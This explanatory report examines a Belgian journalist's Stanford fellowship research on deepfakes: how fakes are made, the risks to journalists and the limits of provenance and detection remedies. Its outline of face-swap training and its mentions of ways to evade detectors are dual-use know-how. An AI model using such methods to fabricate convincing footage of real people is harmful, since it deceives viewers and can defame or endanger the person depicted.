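# Tom Van de Weghe's Stanford fellowship research on deepfakes, 2018–19

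## What did Tom Van de Weghe set out to study at Stanford?

Tom Van de Weghe, a Belgian television journalist at VRT, the country's Dutch-language public broadcaster, spent the 2018–19 academic year at Stanford University studying deepfakes as a John S. Knight (JSK) Journalism Fellow. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, so that it passes for real. Van de Weghe wanted to make people aware of deepfakes and find ways to fight them. He later wrote about the research in an essay on Medium, but this account is based on his interviews, institutional pages and reporting by others.

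He came to the subject from foreign reporting, having spent most of his working life making television footage. JSK Fellowships' announcement of his class listed three master's degrees, in Slavic philology, communication studies and international politics, and awards he won in 2006 for a documentary about Chinese gambling in European football. In 2007 he opened Belgian television's first China bureau, and in China he saw how a state could mistreat people who shoot television footage. He stayed in Asia until September 2012, according to Fonds Pascal Decroos, a Flemish fund for investigative journalism, and reported from places where foreign reporters are seldom welcome, including North Korea, Tibet and Xinjiang. He then ran VRT's Washington bureau until the end of 2016, covering two presidential elections and interviewing Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. After returning to Brussels, he worked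 as a geopolitical risk analyst.

The JSK Fellowship, which dates from 1966, brings journalists to Stanford to work on problems in journalism. Van de Weghe's class had 17 members from seven countries. Each spent ten months on a project, starting in September 2018, and could approach people across the university. "Perhaps the only place where you don't see fellows is brain ..." the programme's director, Dawn Garcia, told Béchard (2019), in *Deceit Gets Smarter. Can Truth Keep Up?*, a long article for the alumni magazine *Stanford*. By the time they arrived, the programme had shifted its focus to how technology was disrupting journalism. Van de Weghe's project on fake video fitted that focus well, and the programme's announcement of the 2018–19 class put misinformation first among the problems that fellows would take on.

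### What counted as a deepfake

The word "deepfake" was less than a year old when Van de Weghe arrived at Stanford. It comes from an anonymous Reddit user called Deepfakes, who began posting AI-made material in November 2017, according to Knowable Magazine. The early clips were mostly pornography that put the face of a celebrity, or of a private person being targeted, on a performer's body.

"Synthetic media" is the neutral name for anything AI generates, whether or not its maker means to deceive. Van de Weghe used the term more narrowly, for benign cases. In a podcast interview published in November 2019, which its Belgian producer, nexxworks, wrote up as *Fake news is a psychological problem rather than a technological one*, he gave the example of a Florida museum that had "revived" Salvador Dalí to talk to visitors. He also thought a newsroom might use the technique to correct a wrong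 name or figure in a recorded report without refilming it.

The techniques are the same in both cases, and the maker's intention does not always settle which word fits. Béchard writes that a Belgian party, the Socialistische Partij Anders, commissioned a video of Trump urging Belgians to pull out of the Paris climate agreement. The party wanted a discussion, and had its fake Trump admit at the end that the real one had said no such thing. Many viewers believed it anyway and were furious. The party meant the video as satire or campaigning, but it was a deepfake to the people it fooled. An essay from the research programme AlgoSoc points out that political uses of synthetic media go well beyond disinformation, and the Belgian video was an early case in which these categories overlapped.

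A shallow-fake is a misleading clip made without AI, using ordinary editing such as cutting or changing the speed. The best-known example dates from November 2018, two months into Van de Weghe's fellowship. CNN correspondent Jim Acosta had argued with Trump at a press conference while a White House aide reached for his microphone. The conspiracy site Infowars distributed a version that sped up the movement of Acosta's arm, so that he seemed to strike her, and the White House cited the video when it took away his press pass. The following September, Paris and Donovan (2019) coined "cheap fake" for much the same thing in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*. They argued that people had never needed machine learning to deceive an audience with pictures.

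### How people made them

In January 2019 the freelance journalist Mikael Thalen found a video of the actress Jennifer Lawrence speaking at the Golden Globes with the face of the actor Steve Buscemi, and shared it on Twitter. Kelleher (2019) reported on it in *Fortune* as a sign of how realistic such clips had become. The video was a face swap, the most common kind of deepfake at the time. Face swaps were usually made roughly as follows.

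The maker gathered hundreds or thousands of pictures of each face, from as many angles and with as many expressions as possible, which is easy for film actors. Software cut the faces out and lined them up. Then the maker trained a neural network with an encoder, which squeezes a picture of a face down to a short list of numbers, and decoders, which rebuild the picture from those numbers. The network used one encoder for both people and a separate decoder for each. Because the encoder has to work for both faces, its numbers come to represent things any face can do, such as tilting, frowning or opening its mouth. Each decoder learns what one particular person looks like. After hours or days of training, the maker ran every frame of Lawrence's speech through the encoder and fed the numbers to Buscemi's decoder, which drew Buscemi's face with Lawrence's expression. Finally, the maker pasted the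 new face into the frame, matched the skin tone and softened the edges.

A lip-sync fake keeps the person's own face and replaces only the mouth. The maker starts with genuine footage of someone talking and trains a network to match speech sounds to the shapes of that person's lips. New audio comes from an impersonator, old recordings cut together or a synthetic voice. The network generates mouth shapes to match the new audio, and the software blends them into the original video. Maneesh Agrawala, a computer scientist at Stanford, was developing a tool of this kind for film and television editors, which alters the video to match changes the editor makes to the transcript. Agrawala acknowledged to Béchard that people could misuse it.

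According to Stanford Engineering, face swaps were fairly crude and usually left traces that a computer could detect. Lip-sync fakes are harder to spot because they alter far less of the image. They are also more awkward for a newsroom, because an editor who checks the room, the suit and the date against other recordings of the same speech will find that they all match, even though the words are false.

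A faker in 2026 no longer needs an original clip. A video generator typically starts from random noise and refines it step by step into footage that fits a typed description. The Google app that Verheyden (2025) covered for VRT in *Vernieuwde AI-app van Google die realistische video's mét geluid maakt, roept vragen* also supplies the sound.

### Three descriptions of one project

It is hard to tell exactly what Van de Weghe originally planned to do at Stanford. JSK's announcement of the class describes his career but not his project. Three descriptions of the project date from his time at Stanford or just after it.

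According to a Fonds Pascal Decroos biography from the months when he was living in Menlo Park, next to the university, Van de Weghe was researching the effect of AI and blockchain on journalism, with a focus on "video forensics and authentication". (A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that nobody can quietly rewrite an old entry.) *Tom Van de Weghe*, his speaker page for the International Journalism Festival in Perugia, similarly describes a 2019 JSK fellow who was exploring deep learning and blockchain as ways to detect deepfake videos and authenticate footage. In Béchard's July 2019 article, the project was to create instructional material that newsrooms could use to identify deepfakes and stop them from spreading.

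The two biographies suggest a technical inquiry into both forensics and authentication, while Béchard's version sounds more like teaching. Forensics means detecting from a file's content whether someone generated or altered it. Authentication means trying to show that a file is genuine, for instance through provenance, a checkable record of where the file came from and how people have edited it.

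Each writer probably described a different part of one loosely defined project. A guide to deepfakes for newsrooms would have to tell journalists how to examine a suspect clip and how to vouch for their own, and those are the two subjects that the biographies name. Nobody who wrote about Van de Weghe dates a change of plan from building a tool to writing a handbook, and the descriptions make sense without one.

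The scope of his project was loose. Béchard writes that Van de Weghe also investigated how AI can silence journalists without physical force, and followed the progress of facial recognition in China. Van de Weghe gave the broadest description himself, when he told nexxworks a few months after the fellowship that he thought many people were playing the problem down, so he used his time at Stanford to raise awareness of it and look for remedies.

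### Whom he worked with, and what came of it

Few names appear in the record. Van de Weghe told nexxworks that Stanford academics at first accused him of being a typical journalist fearmonger, so he must have discussed the subject with some of them, but he did not name them. He also described Sherlock AI, a program that detects deepfakes automatically, and said fellow students at Stanford had made it. He did not claim to have worked on it.

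Béchard names no research partner for Van de Weghe, though he does for two other fellows in the class: Marina Walker Guevara was working with the computer scientist Chris Ré's laboratory on finding signs of money laundering in leaked documents, and Geraldine Moriba was working with the doctoral student Will Crichton, whose software counts who gets screen time on television news. Béchard also quotes many Stanford experts on AI and the media, including Agrawala, but he interviewed them himself, so their appearance in the same article as Van de Weghe doesn't show that they advised him.

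Van de Weghe's classmate Mandy Jenkins had been editor-in-chief of Storyful, a company that checks eyewitness video for newsrooms. According to Nieman Lab, she thought newsrooms still had time to invest in training and public education before high-quality fakes became widespread, which is nearly the same argument as the one for Van de Weghe's project. They may have compared notes during the ten-month fellowship, but there is no record that they worked together.

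All of this suggests that Van de Weghe was conducting a journalist's inquiry. He read, asked around, listened to people who disagreed with him and formed a view. At the same university, Agrawala and the postdoctoral researcher Ohad Fried were working with Hany Farid and Shruti Agarwal of Berkeley on a tool to detect lip-sync fakes. Laboratory research of that kind produces a method with an error rate that other researchers can test, whereas Van de Weghe's inquiry produced judgements. They deserve the weight one gives to a well-travelled reporter who has spent a year on a question. That can be a lot of weight on how newsrooms or governments behave, and rather less on whether a piece of software works.

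In its *Class of 2019* list, JSK Fellowships calls him a "JSK Journalism Fellow". By November 2019, nexxworks was introducing him as a "Visiting Research Fellow" and a "deepfake expert", which makes him sound more like a faculty member.

Ordinary web searches turn up no scientific paper, software or newsroom course under his name. A paper may still exist, since such searches are a poor way to find research papers. The lack of a course is more surprising, because the stated goal in July 2019 was teaching material for newsrooms, which is of little use unless people can find it. He may have used it inside VRT, included it in his talks, or never finished it. VRT did produce an "EDUbox" on artificial intelligence, a teaching kit that lets pupils play with neural networks and facial recognition, and he recommended it in the nexxworks interview. But it was for secondary schools, and nothing in the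 interview suggests that he wrote it.

He demonstrably spoke and wrote about deepfakes. Besides the Medium essay and the podcast, there is a presentation, *Staying on top of deep fakes*, which he gave in January 2020 at a production technology seminar run by the European Broadcasting Union, the association of public broadcasters to which VRT belongs. The audience suited his aim of getting newsrooms to prepare. The second half of the title was "an opportunity", so he evidently did not present deepfakes only as a threat.

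A later speaker biography, SuperNova's *Tom Van de Weghe*, makes a much larger claim, crediting him with "pioneering research on deepfakes and AI-driven disinformation" that shaped "the global conversation" on synthetic media. Event organisers write such biographies to attract audiences, but "pioneering" is fair if it only means early, since he took up deepfakes when the word was months old and most newsrooms had not yet encountered one. He was not alone, even among journalists. Heather Bryant, a former JSK fellow, warned in Nieman Lab in 2018 that newsrooms were not ready for the people trying to deceive them. Nobody has pointed to a finding or method of his that other researchers went on to use, as a stronger sense of "pioneering" would require.

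## Why did he think deepfakes threatened journalism, and who disagreed?

Van de Weghe's fears about deepfakes came as much from China as from Stanford. He argued that governments could use AI to silence reporters without causing a scandal, or call a true video a deepfake and punish whoever made it. He also thought fakes had become so convincing and easy to make that anyone could be a victim. Some people at Stanford thought he was exaggerating, and others worried more about something else.

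### Silencing a reporter without a scandal

In late November 2008, three months after the Beijing Olympics, Van de Weghe went to Henan province with an Australian cameraman and a Belgian-Chinese assistant to report on AIDS. Local governments and businesses there had bought blood plasma from farmers in the 1990s, and contaminated equipment had infected thousands of people with HIV. According to Béchard, Van de Weghe had arranged to interview the director of an orphanage but arrived to find the man under arrest, so the crew interviewed the director's wife in an alley.

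The most detailed account from the time is the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Belgian TV Crew Assaulted* (2008). A policeman questioned the crew, two unmarked cars followed them for hours, then a group of men surrounded them and made them hand over a tape. As the crew tried to get back to the airport, eight men stopped their van on a dark road, dragged them out and beat them until they gave up their tapes, identity cards and belongings. Van de Weghe said, "I thought they were going to kill us."

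Accounts differ on who the attackers were. Béchard calls them police, but local people told the crew they were village and county officials. The Henan government said that AIDS patients who feared for their image had stopped the van and a tussle had followed, an account Bandurski (2008) translated with open disbelief in *China says AIDS sufferers led attack on Belgian TV crew*. In January 2009, five local officials undermined that account by signing a handwritten apology and enclosing a cheque for about 150 euros. VRT also said, in a statement the correspondents' club reprinted in *FCCC Notes Apology, Partial Redress For Henan Beating* (2009), that Van de Weghe got some tapes back, but not the one that showed the attack. He assumed that higher authorities had forced the officials to write.

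The trouble that the beating caused the government mattered for his later argument. The club pointed out in *Government Must Punish Thugs Who Beat Up Belgian TV Crew* (2008) that it came about a month after Beijing announced new rules for foreign reporters, and newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* picked up the story. Van de Weghe believed that China then found a quieter method. After more bad publicity in 2009, Béchard writes, the government rolled back press freedoms and relied on automated systems that tracked journalists and removed their work from the internet. There had been cameras before, Van de Weghe said, but "AI became the unifying element". He thought that if he tried to reach Henan now, the authorities would stop him from boarding the plane. Many journalists he knew had quit or begun to censor themselves.

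This is one correspondent's account, and the dates are a little doubtful. Face recognition good enough to search a large camera network matured after 2012, the year he left Asia. The tracking in 2009 probably relied more on police work, phone monitoring and keyword filters than on anything people would now call AI. Jennifer Pan, who studies Chinese politics and communication at Stanford, told Béchard that the state had already suppressed dissent so thoroughly that AI would probably add only a little.

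Unlike surveillance, a deepfake could discredit a reporter as well as obstruct one. Van de Weghe told Béchard that China could use one to make a reporter or dissident appear to say anything, and he stressed how much surveillance video the country had stored. Face swaps and lip-sync fakes need footage of the target, so a state that films its people extensively has plenty of material.

Harassers had already used a cruder version of the method against the Indian reporter Rana Ayyub, targeting her with a pornographic deepfake, as Zong noted in a March 2019 blog post, *How Do Deepfakes Do Harm?* Such cases have since multiplied. *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, counts at least 100 journalists in 27 countries targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025, and the group could count only the cases it found. But many of the fakes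 imitate a news programme, which suggests that their makers often want to use a journalist's credibility rather than destroy it. Van de Weghe was right that journalists would become targets, but the numbers don't show that governments are mainly responsible.

### Calling a true video fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a liar gains once people know that convincing fakes exist. Someone caught on camera can say the recording is fake, and the excuse becomes more plausible as fakes improve. Van de Weghe described a harsher version to Béchard, in which a regime could label an accurate but sensitive video report a deepfake and then prosecute the journalists or human rights defenders who produced it. Unlike a politician in a democracy, a government that controls the police and the courts doesn't have to persuade voters that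 the video is fake.

Van de Weghe was responding to a Chinese bill. In *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed*, Cao (2019) reported for *China Daily* that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress discussed a draft in April 2019 that would ban using technology to distort another person's picture or mimic a voice. Two months earlier, a clip that put the actress Yang Mi's face on another star in a television series had amused and worried Chinese internet users. Shen Chunyao, a senior legislator, said that misuse of AI also "harms national security and the public interest", wording that a prosecutor could apply to a great deal of journalism.

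The law that came out of the draft was milder than Van de Weghe feared. It is part of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), in force since January 2021. Article 1019 forbids falsifying someone's image with information technology, and Article 1023 extends the protection of a person's likeness to the voice. The remedies are civil. The person in the picture can, for instance, sue to have the material removed or to get an apology. Journalists may use a person's image without consent when news reporting makes it unavoidable. They aren't liable if their reporting in the public interest damages someone's reputation, unless they fabricated or distorted facts, failed to check seriously inaccurate material or used insulting language. An official could still sue over a true video by claiming that the reporter had fabricated it, but the suit couldn't send anyone to prison.

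The power to punish came from other rules, including the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for using AI to generate or edit text, sound, images and video. The rules ban its use to produce fake news or harm the image of the nation, and they require conspicuous labels on material that could mislead the public. Companies that offer such tools must check users' identities and report false information to the authorities. Offenders can face police sanctions, or prosecution if they have committed a crime. Police can also use an older public-order law that allows five to ten days' detention for spreading rumours, as the Guangdong news site Newsgd explained in a report on AI images passed off as earthquake pictures.

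Van de Weghe had spotted a weakness in the draft. Because the rules apply only to synthetic material, whoever decides what is synthetic also decides whom the police can punish.

There is no confirmed case of the kind he described. Early enforcement dealt with invented stories. Hamilton (2023) reports in *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* that police in Gansu province detained a man for using ChatGPT to write about a train crash that never happened, in one of the first actions under the 2023 rules. In a later case reported by China Daily, a woman surnamed Dong mass-produced AI-written stories for money. The police accepted that she had believed the stories were true but still called her reckless.

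A case from Shanghai seems closer to what Van de Weghe had predicted. On 12 February 2026, the ground collapsed at a station site on the city's new Jiamin metro line, swallowing temporary buildings, according to Caixin's *Sinkhole Swallows Shanghai Metro Work Site* (2026). Footage spread quickly. Chinese state media then called a widely shared video of a road collapse AI-generated, and police detained a 49-year-old woman named Luo for claiming that a metro site had partly caved in, according to TRT World's *Chinese police detain woman over fake AI-generated video of Shanghai road collapse*.

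But the police notice concerned a site in Jiading district, while Gulf News' *Monster sinkhole swallows Shanghai road intersection* (2026) places the real collapse in Minhang district. Luo may have invented a second accident, or she may have described the real one and got the district wrong. The footage doesn't resolve this. An Agence France-Presse reporter saw a large crater at the place in the videos, according to Khaleej Times' *China* (2026), but the agency could not confirm that the videos were genuine, and its verification tools suggested that someone might have made or enhanced them with AI. Even when an event is real, a news agency may be unable to verify footage of it, which would leave a person in Luo's position with little to offer in her defence.

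Van de Weghe identified a real gap in the law, but nobody has yet shown a government exploiting it against a journalist. The lack of a confirmed case is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders never hear about most Chinese censorship.

Outside China, people who dismiss something as AI-generated usually can't have anyone arrested for it. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the violence. He didn't identify the images, which Popular AI (2026) complained about in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*. He may well have been right about some of them, but such a general accusation also casts doubt on real footage of the riots.

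*«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), by the Greek technology writer Βλαχάκης (2026), describes genuine videos that people have dismissed as fake, including cases involving Tesla and the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. It also describes a study of more than 15,000 Americans by the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five survey experiments, people learned of real political scandals and then read a response from the politician. Politicians who falsely claimed that the story was misinformation gained more support than those who apologised or kept quiet. The false claims worked when people had read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen it on video.

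That is good news for television reporters, but it may not last. The researchers collected their data before convincing video generators reached the public, and people who have since seen hundreds of good fakes may be more likely to doubt a real recording.

### "We have always had Photoshop"

Stanford academics at first accused Van de Weghe of fearmongering, and many other people told him that Photoshop had made fake pictures possible long ago. He told nexxworks that the point about Photoshop was "completely true", but that the technology had since become much more powerful and its results harder to detect, and that the tools were now so simple that almost anyone could use them. He gave the example of Zao, a Chinese app that put users' faces into film clips and had become hugely popular that autumn. He said anyone could therefore be a victim, not only film stars or politicians.

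Zao was a fairly weak example. Its users chose from ready-made clips, so they could put a colleague in a film scene but couldn't make him appear to confess to a crime. Pornographic deepfakes would have supported Van de Weghe's argument better. Zong describes how, by March 2019, a program called FakeApp let people without expertise make face swaps, and users of online message boards were requesting pornographic fakes of specific individuals.

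Zong also distinguished two kinds of harm that Van de Weghe's warnings tend to treat as one. A fake political speech does damage only if people believe it, but a pornographic fake hurts the person in it even if every viewer knows it is false. An app that makes such videos easy to produce therefore creates victims even when the results are unconvincing. On political deepfakes, Zong sided more with the sceptics. Journalists had quickly exposed most of the few that existed, and a faker could mislead people more easily by cutting a real clip out of context.

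Journalists may be more alarmed than other specialists in disinformation. For *On the same page?* (2026), Weikmann, Wouters, Tulin and colleagues surveyed 92 European specialists between January and May 2025: 47 academics, 29 fact-checkers and 16 journalists. They asked how strongly respondents agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI-generated disinformation would make people stop believing anything they see. Journalists averaged 5.81, academics 4.85 and fact-checkers 4.62. The fact-checkers were also the most confident in their ability to deal with such material.

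The survey included only sixteen journalists, and it measured opinions, which can't show who is right. On most other questions the three professions agreed. Ninety per cent of all respondents expected AI-generated disinformation to cause confusion about what is real, and 69 per cent expected it to undermine democratic debate. Most also thought the alarm was partly a moral panic of the kind new technologies provoke. The Stanford sceptics and Van de Weghe could both have found support in these answers, since many respondents evidently held both views.

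### Real footage and general doubt

Maneesh Agrawala was building a tool that could have produced deepfakes, but he considered them a relatively minor threat. "The problem," he told Béchard, "is fundamentally a person lying." He argued that most propaganda misrepresents what real pictures show. This objection is more serious than the one about Photoshop because it applies even if deepfake software gets better and cheaper. If liars already get what they want with real footage, they have little reason to use deepfakes.

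The Acosta clip supports him, because it was a real recording that somebody had merely sped up. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who works on detecting online deceit, called it "the most worrisome" altered video he had seen. The clip is also a small example of what Van de Weghe feared from China, a government using a doctored video against a journalist, though this edit didn't require AI. Detecting the edit didn't help Acosta much, because the officials who cited the clip were also the ones who could exclude him.

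The Belgian socialists' fake Trump video supports Van de Weghe's view. It was an actual deepfake, and according to Zong it fooled most of the people who commented on it online. Commenters are a poor sample of viewers, since people who take a video seriously have more reason to reply angrily. Still, the video shows that a deepfake could mislead many people as early as 2018, even with an admission at the end that it was fake.

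Later research supports Agrawala's view on deception. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026), an opinion piece that reviews recent studies, concludes that deepfakes can mislead people, but not necessarily more than a false written story or a real photograph in the wrong context. The argument that deepfakes are especially dangerous because people believe what they see therefore looks weaker than it did in 2019.

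Hancock instead thought the greatest risk might be that deceptive AI would "muddy the water" and make people more sceptical of all media, when trust in journalism was already low. He said discrediting journalism was the first rule in the authoritarian handbook. On this view, a fake can do harm even if nobody believes it, because viewers who know video can be faked may stop believing honest reports too. The evidence here is more worrying, because according to the AlgoSoc essay, both experiments and field studies have found that people who see deepfakes then trust news less, even when it is real. AlgoSoc calls this research early and doesn't say how large the drop is.

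Hancock's worry fits with Van de Weghe's fear about true videos, since a public that doubts everything is easier to persuade that a real recording is fake. But it also means that warnings about deepfakes can do harm by spreading that doubt. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, told *News Report 2019* that journalists shouldn't rush into a "you-can't-believe-anything-approach". He said it would damage trust before there were enough fakes to justify it, and would help people who want to call everything fake news. Gregory took deepfakes seriously and wanted newsrooms to prepare, in part because they would often have to prove that a supposed deepfake was a real video. Van de Weghe told nexxworks later in 2019 that everything online could be fake, which is close to the message Gregory was warning against.

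### The good uses

Van de Weghe's view softened in one respect at Stanford. He told Béchard that, as a journalist looking for balance, he had found it helpful to learn that some people welcomed synthetic media as a way to tell news stories and create content. By November 2019 he was citing good uses himself. Besides the Dalí museum, he mentioned adapting films for audiences in other languages, making drama series more cheaply and training sales staff with lifelike scenarios. He also suggested that a company could have an AI news anchor, like those in China, present its monthly update. Béchard mentions the same anchors in a passage on how the Chinese state controls the media.

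The BBC had already tested deepfake translation with a video of its presenter Matthew Amroliwala speaking several languages he doesn't know, including Spanish and Mandarin. The video was convincing enough to alarm people as well as impress them. AlgoSoc reports that politicians in India's 2024 election used the technique on themselves to address voters in other languages. These uses are fairly easy to defend because the speaker has agreed to the alteration and the message is still their own.

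Van de Weghe's idea of correcting errors in recorded news reports is risky because the reporter's own employer would be making a lip-sync fake of the reporter. He added that newsrooms would have to take care that such uses did not turn "too dark". If a broadcaster made these corrections without telling its viewers, a politician who wanted to dismiss its footage as fake could truthfully say that the broadcaster had altered what people said on camera.

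## What remedies did he favour, and do they work?

In his November 2019 interview, Van de Weghe described three technical remedies for deepfakes: a blockchain that records where each part of a video came from, a cryptographic mark on the file, and software that detects fakes. He argued that technology alone would not solve the problem, because people rarely check a clip that confirms what they already believe.

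### A record for every segment

Van de Weghe suggested a provenance tool that would give every segment of a video "a sort of smart contract", nexxworks reports. A smart contract is a small program on a blockchain that applies fixed rules automatically. He didn't go into detail.

Suppose VRT makes a report with three segments: the reporter's introduction, an interview with a minister and some street footage. Before publishing it, VRT runs each segment through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. VRT writes the three fingerprints to the blockchain, along with the date and the name of whoever supplied each segment. The smart contract might allow only VRT to add later entries, such as a corrected version.

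A week later, someone posts a copy in which lip-sync software has changed the minister's answer. A suspicious viewer uses a program to recompute the fingerprints. The introduction and the street footage match the record, but the interview does not. The viewer knows which segment to compare with the original.

Harmless changes would also break the match. Social media platforms compress uploaded videos, so a faithful copy of the report would fail on all three segments. VRT could register every version it knew of, or use a looser fingerprint that still matches after compression, but a looser fingerprint might miss a small change around the mouth.

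Even a perfect match proves only that a segment has not changed since VRT registered it. The fingerprints still match if someone staged the street scene, if an agency sold VRT a fake, or if a real clip has a false caption, which Agrawala thought was the more common kind of deception. *Telling right from wrong*, an overview by Paraschivoiu on a European Union digital skills site that she updated in August 2026, cites research describing blockchain records of origin as next to impossible to forge. That may be true, but a secure record doesn't help if the first entry was false.

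A missing record is weak evidence that footage is fake, because most genuine footage has none, including nearly all bystanders' phone video. A record can also endanger the person who filmed if it names them. In Henan, Van de Weghe's attackers wanted his tapes, and a public list of who had supplied each one would have helped them. The tool could leave out the names, but viewers would then have less reason to trust the footage.

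### Signatures and watermarks

The nexxworks article also mentions using cryptography to create a "digital watermark signature", which runs together two different techniques.

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. VRT would keep one secret and publish the other. To sign a report, its software would compute the file's fingerprint and use the secret key to turn it into a signature, which is attached to the file. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file. The check fails if somebody has changed the file or signed it with a different key. This works without a blockchain, but a blockchain would add a shared, dated record that VRT itself could not quietly rewrite.

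A watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound that people don't notice but software can find. It should survive compression and cropping, which break an ordinary signature. Publishers can watermark genuine footage, but much of the recent interest is in having AI generators watermark their output. That watermark shows that a video is synthetic, whereas VRT's signature would show that a video came from VRT.

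A faker can remove a signature or choose a generator that adds no watermark. The European Union's AI Act tries to close the second gap. According to Paraschivoiu, since 2 August 2026 companies that provide generators have had to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and publishers have had to disclose realistic synthetic content. This should catch many people who use commercial apps without thinking about it, but will do less about someone who runs an open model on their own computer and switches the watermark off.

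Newsrooms have taken up a version of Van de Weghe's idea that is closer to a signature than to a blockchain. Content Credentials, an open standard whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, attach a signed history to a file. The history can list the camera or program that made the file and any later edits. The BBC's verification team began showing Content Credentials with some of its material in 2024. It is unclear how many newsrooms use them routinely in 2026. Until most do, the lack of credentials gives viewers no reason to suspect a video.

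### How well can software spot a fake?

Van de Weghe's example of detection was Sherlock AI, the program his fellow students had made. It used the same deep-learning techniques that produce deepfakes to look for anomalies in videos. Such programs usually learn from thousands of clips that people have labelled real or fake. A neural network guesses which is which, and the training process adjusts it after each mistake until it picks up small differences, such as a flicker along the edge of a pasted face. It then scores new clips. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for Sherlock AI, so there is no way to judge how good it was.

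Agrawala and his colleagues did publish accuracy figures for their lip-sync detector. People can hardly pronounce B, M or P without closing their lips, so the detector looked for frames where the mouth didn't match the sound. According to Stanford Engineering, they trained it on videos of Barack Obama, and it caught well over 90 per cent of lip-sync fakes of him but only about 81 per cent of those of other speakers.

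Such clues don't last. WITNESS's *Preparing for deepfakes against journalism* (2019) gives the example of blinking. In the summer of 2018 researchers found that people in fake videos blinked unnaturally, and soon after the finding became public, fakers trained their software to produce natural blinking.

Even an accurate detector can mislead a newsroom when fakes are rare. Suppose the newsroom receives 10,000 clips, 1 per cent of them fake, and the detector is right 90 per cent of the time on both real and fake clips.

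| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real clips | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All clips | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 1,080 clips, but only 90 of them, one in twelve, are fake. An editor who rejected every flagged clip would throw out 990 genuine ones. Its flags are much more reliable if journalists use the detector only on clips they already have reason to doubt. If half of those were fake, nine out of ten flags would be correct.

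In 2020, the best detectors scored well below 90 per cent on unfamiliar material. Facebook ran a contest with $1 million in prizes. In *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, Kahn (2020) described it as evidence that researchers were "mostly groping in the dark". The company hired more than 3,000 actors, made 115,000 ten-second videos and altered about 85 per cent of them. More than 2,100 contestants trained their software on these videos. Several programs then scored above 82 per cent on a public test set of 4,000 new clips, also made by Facebook.

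The final test used 10,000 clips that the contestants couldn't see, half of which came from the internet. The winning program, by machine learning engineer Selim Seferbekov, got 65 per cent right. Half the clips were fake, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. If a program with that accuracy made errors equally often on real and fake clips, it would flag 3,530 of the 10,000 clips in the example above, and only 65 of those would be fake.

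Detectors and fakes had both improved by 2025, but detectors still had the weakness that Facebook's contest exposed. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide from Columbia University's Tow Center, reviews studies of audio and video detectors and finds that both types do well on the kinds of fake they were trained on and much worse on others. People who know how a detector works can also get past it, for instance with a filter that smooths out unnatural textures. The guide concludes that journalists can't rely on detectors to catch fakes, but can use them sceptically as one check among several.

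The scores can be confusing too. If a program rates a photograph "70 percent human", a reporter still doesn't know which part somebody changed, or whether the change matters. Researchers at WITNESS who compared popular detectors said it was hard to interpret a result without knowing what the program had trained on and when its makers had last updated it. In 2019, Van de Weghe said journalists should become "some kind of algorithm detectives" and investigate the software that makes decisions about people. He was talking about bias in algorithms generally, but the advice also suits deepfake detectors, and a newsroom that buys one could start by investigating it.

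### The weakest link

Van de Weghe told nexxworks that fake news was much more a psychological problem than a technological one. He said people would not look up where a clip came from just because they could, and he blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. Someone who dislikes a politician and sees a video of her taking a bribe feels no need to check the video's provenance record.

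His argument applies to journalists as well. CJR describes a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists used a detector to help verify suspicious videos. They sometimes relied on it too much, especially when its result matched their first instinct or their other checks were inconclusive. When the result contradicted their other checks, it often just made them less sure. But a detector can also help. Paraschivoiu cites a 2022 study in which people judged videos more accurately after seeing a program's assessment.

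Agrawala reached a similar conclusion from the technical side. He told Stanford Engineering that deepfakes had no long-term technical solution, because detection would get worse as the fakes got better. He wanted more media literacy and some way, possibly through the law, to hold people accountable for deliberately spreading disinformation. He pointed to a doctored interview with Joe Biden, which came to light because the interviewer noticed that someone had changed his question.

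Still, psychology explains only part of the problem. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He denied making them, and several local news outlets said the recording was unverified, but he still received death threats. Police brought in two forensics experts and FBI consultants, and in late April the authorities announced that an employee with a grudge had made the recording with AI. Some listeners may have believed it because it confirmed what they thought of the principal, but even open-minded listeners had no reliable tool for checking it.

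Van de Weghe's argument is a good reason to doubt that millions of viewers will look up fingerprints. It matters less if an editor or a platform does the checking, because one person can then stop a fake before the public sees it.

### Distrust as a starting point

Van de Weghe concluded that "distrust should become the basis of the way we look at online content". If he meant that people should check content before they believe it, the advice is sensible, but he himself objected that they won't check. Distrust without checking amounts to disbelief, and if 1 per cent of clips are fake, someone who disbelieves all of them is wrong 99 per cent of the time.

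Experiments suggest this is a real risk. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think a video was fake, even when it was real, and didn't make them better at spotting manipulated videos.

More specific advice works better. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (2020), Andrew Guess and colleagues tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news. People who read the tips believed false headlines less. They also believed mainstream headlines less, but that drop was smaller, so they got better at telling the two apart. A bare warning that anything could be fake seems to reduce belief in mainstream news about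 as much, without making people better at telling it from false news.

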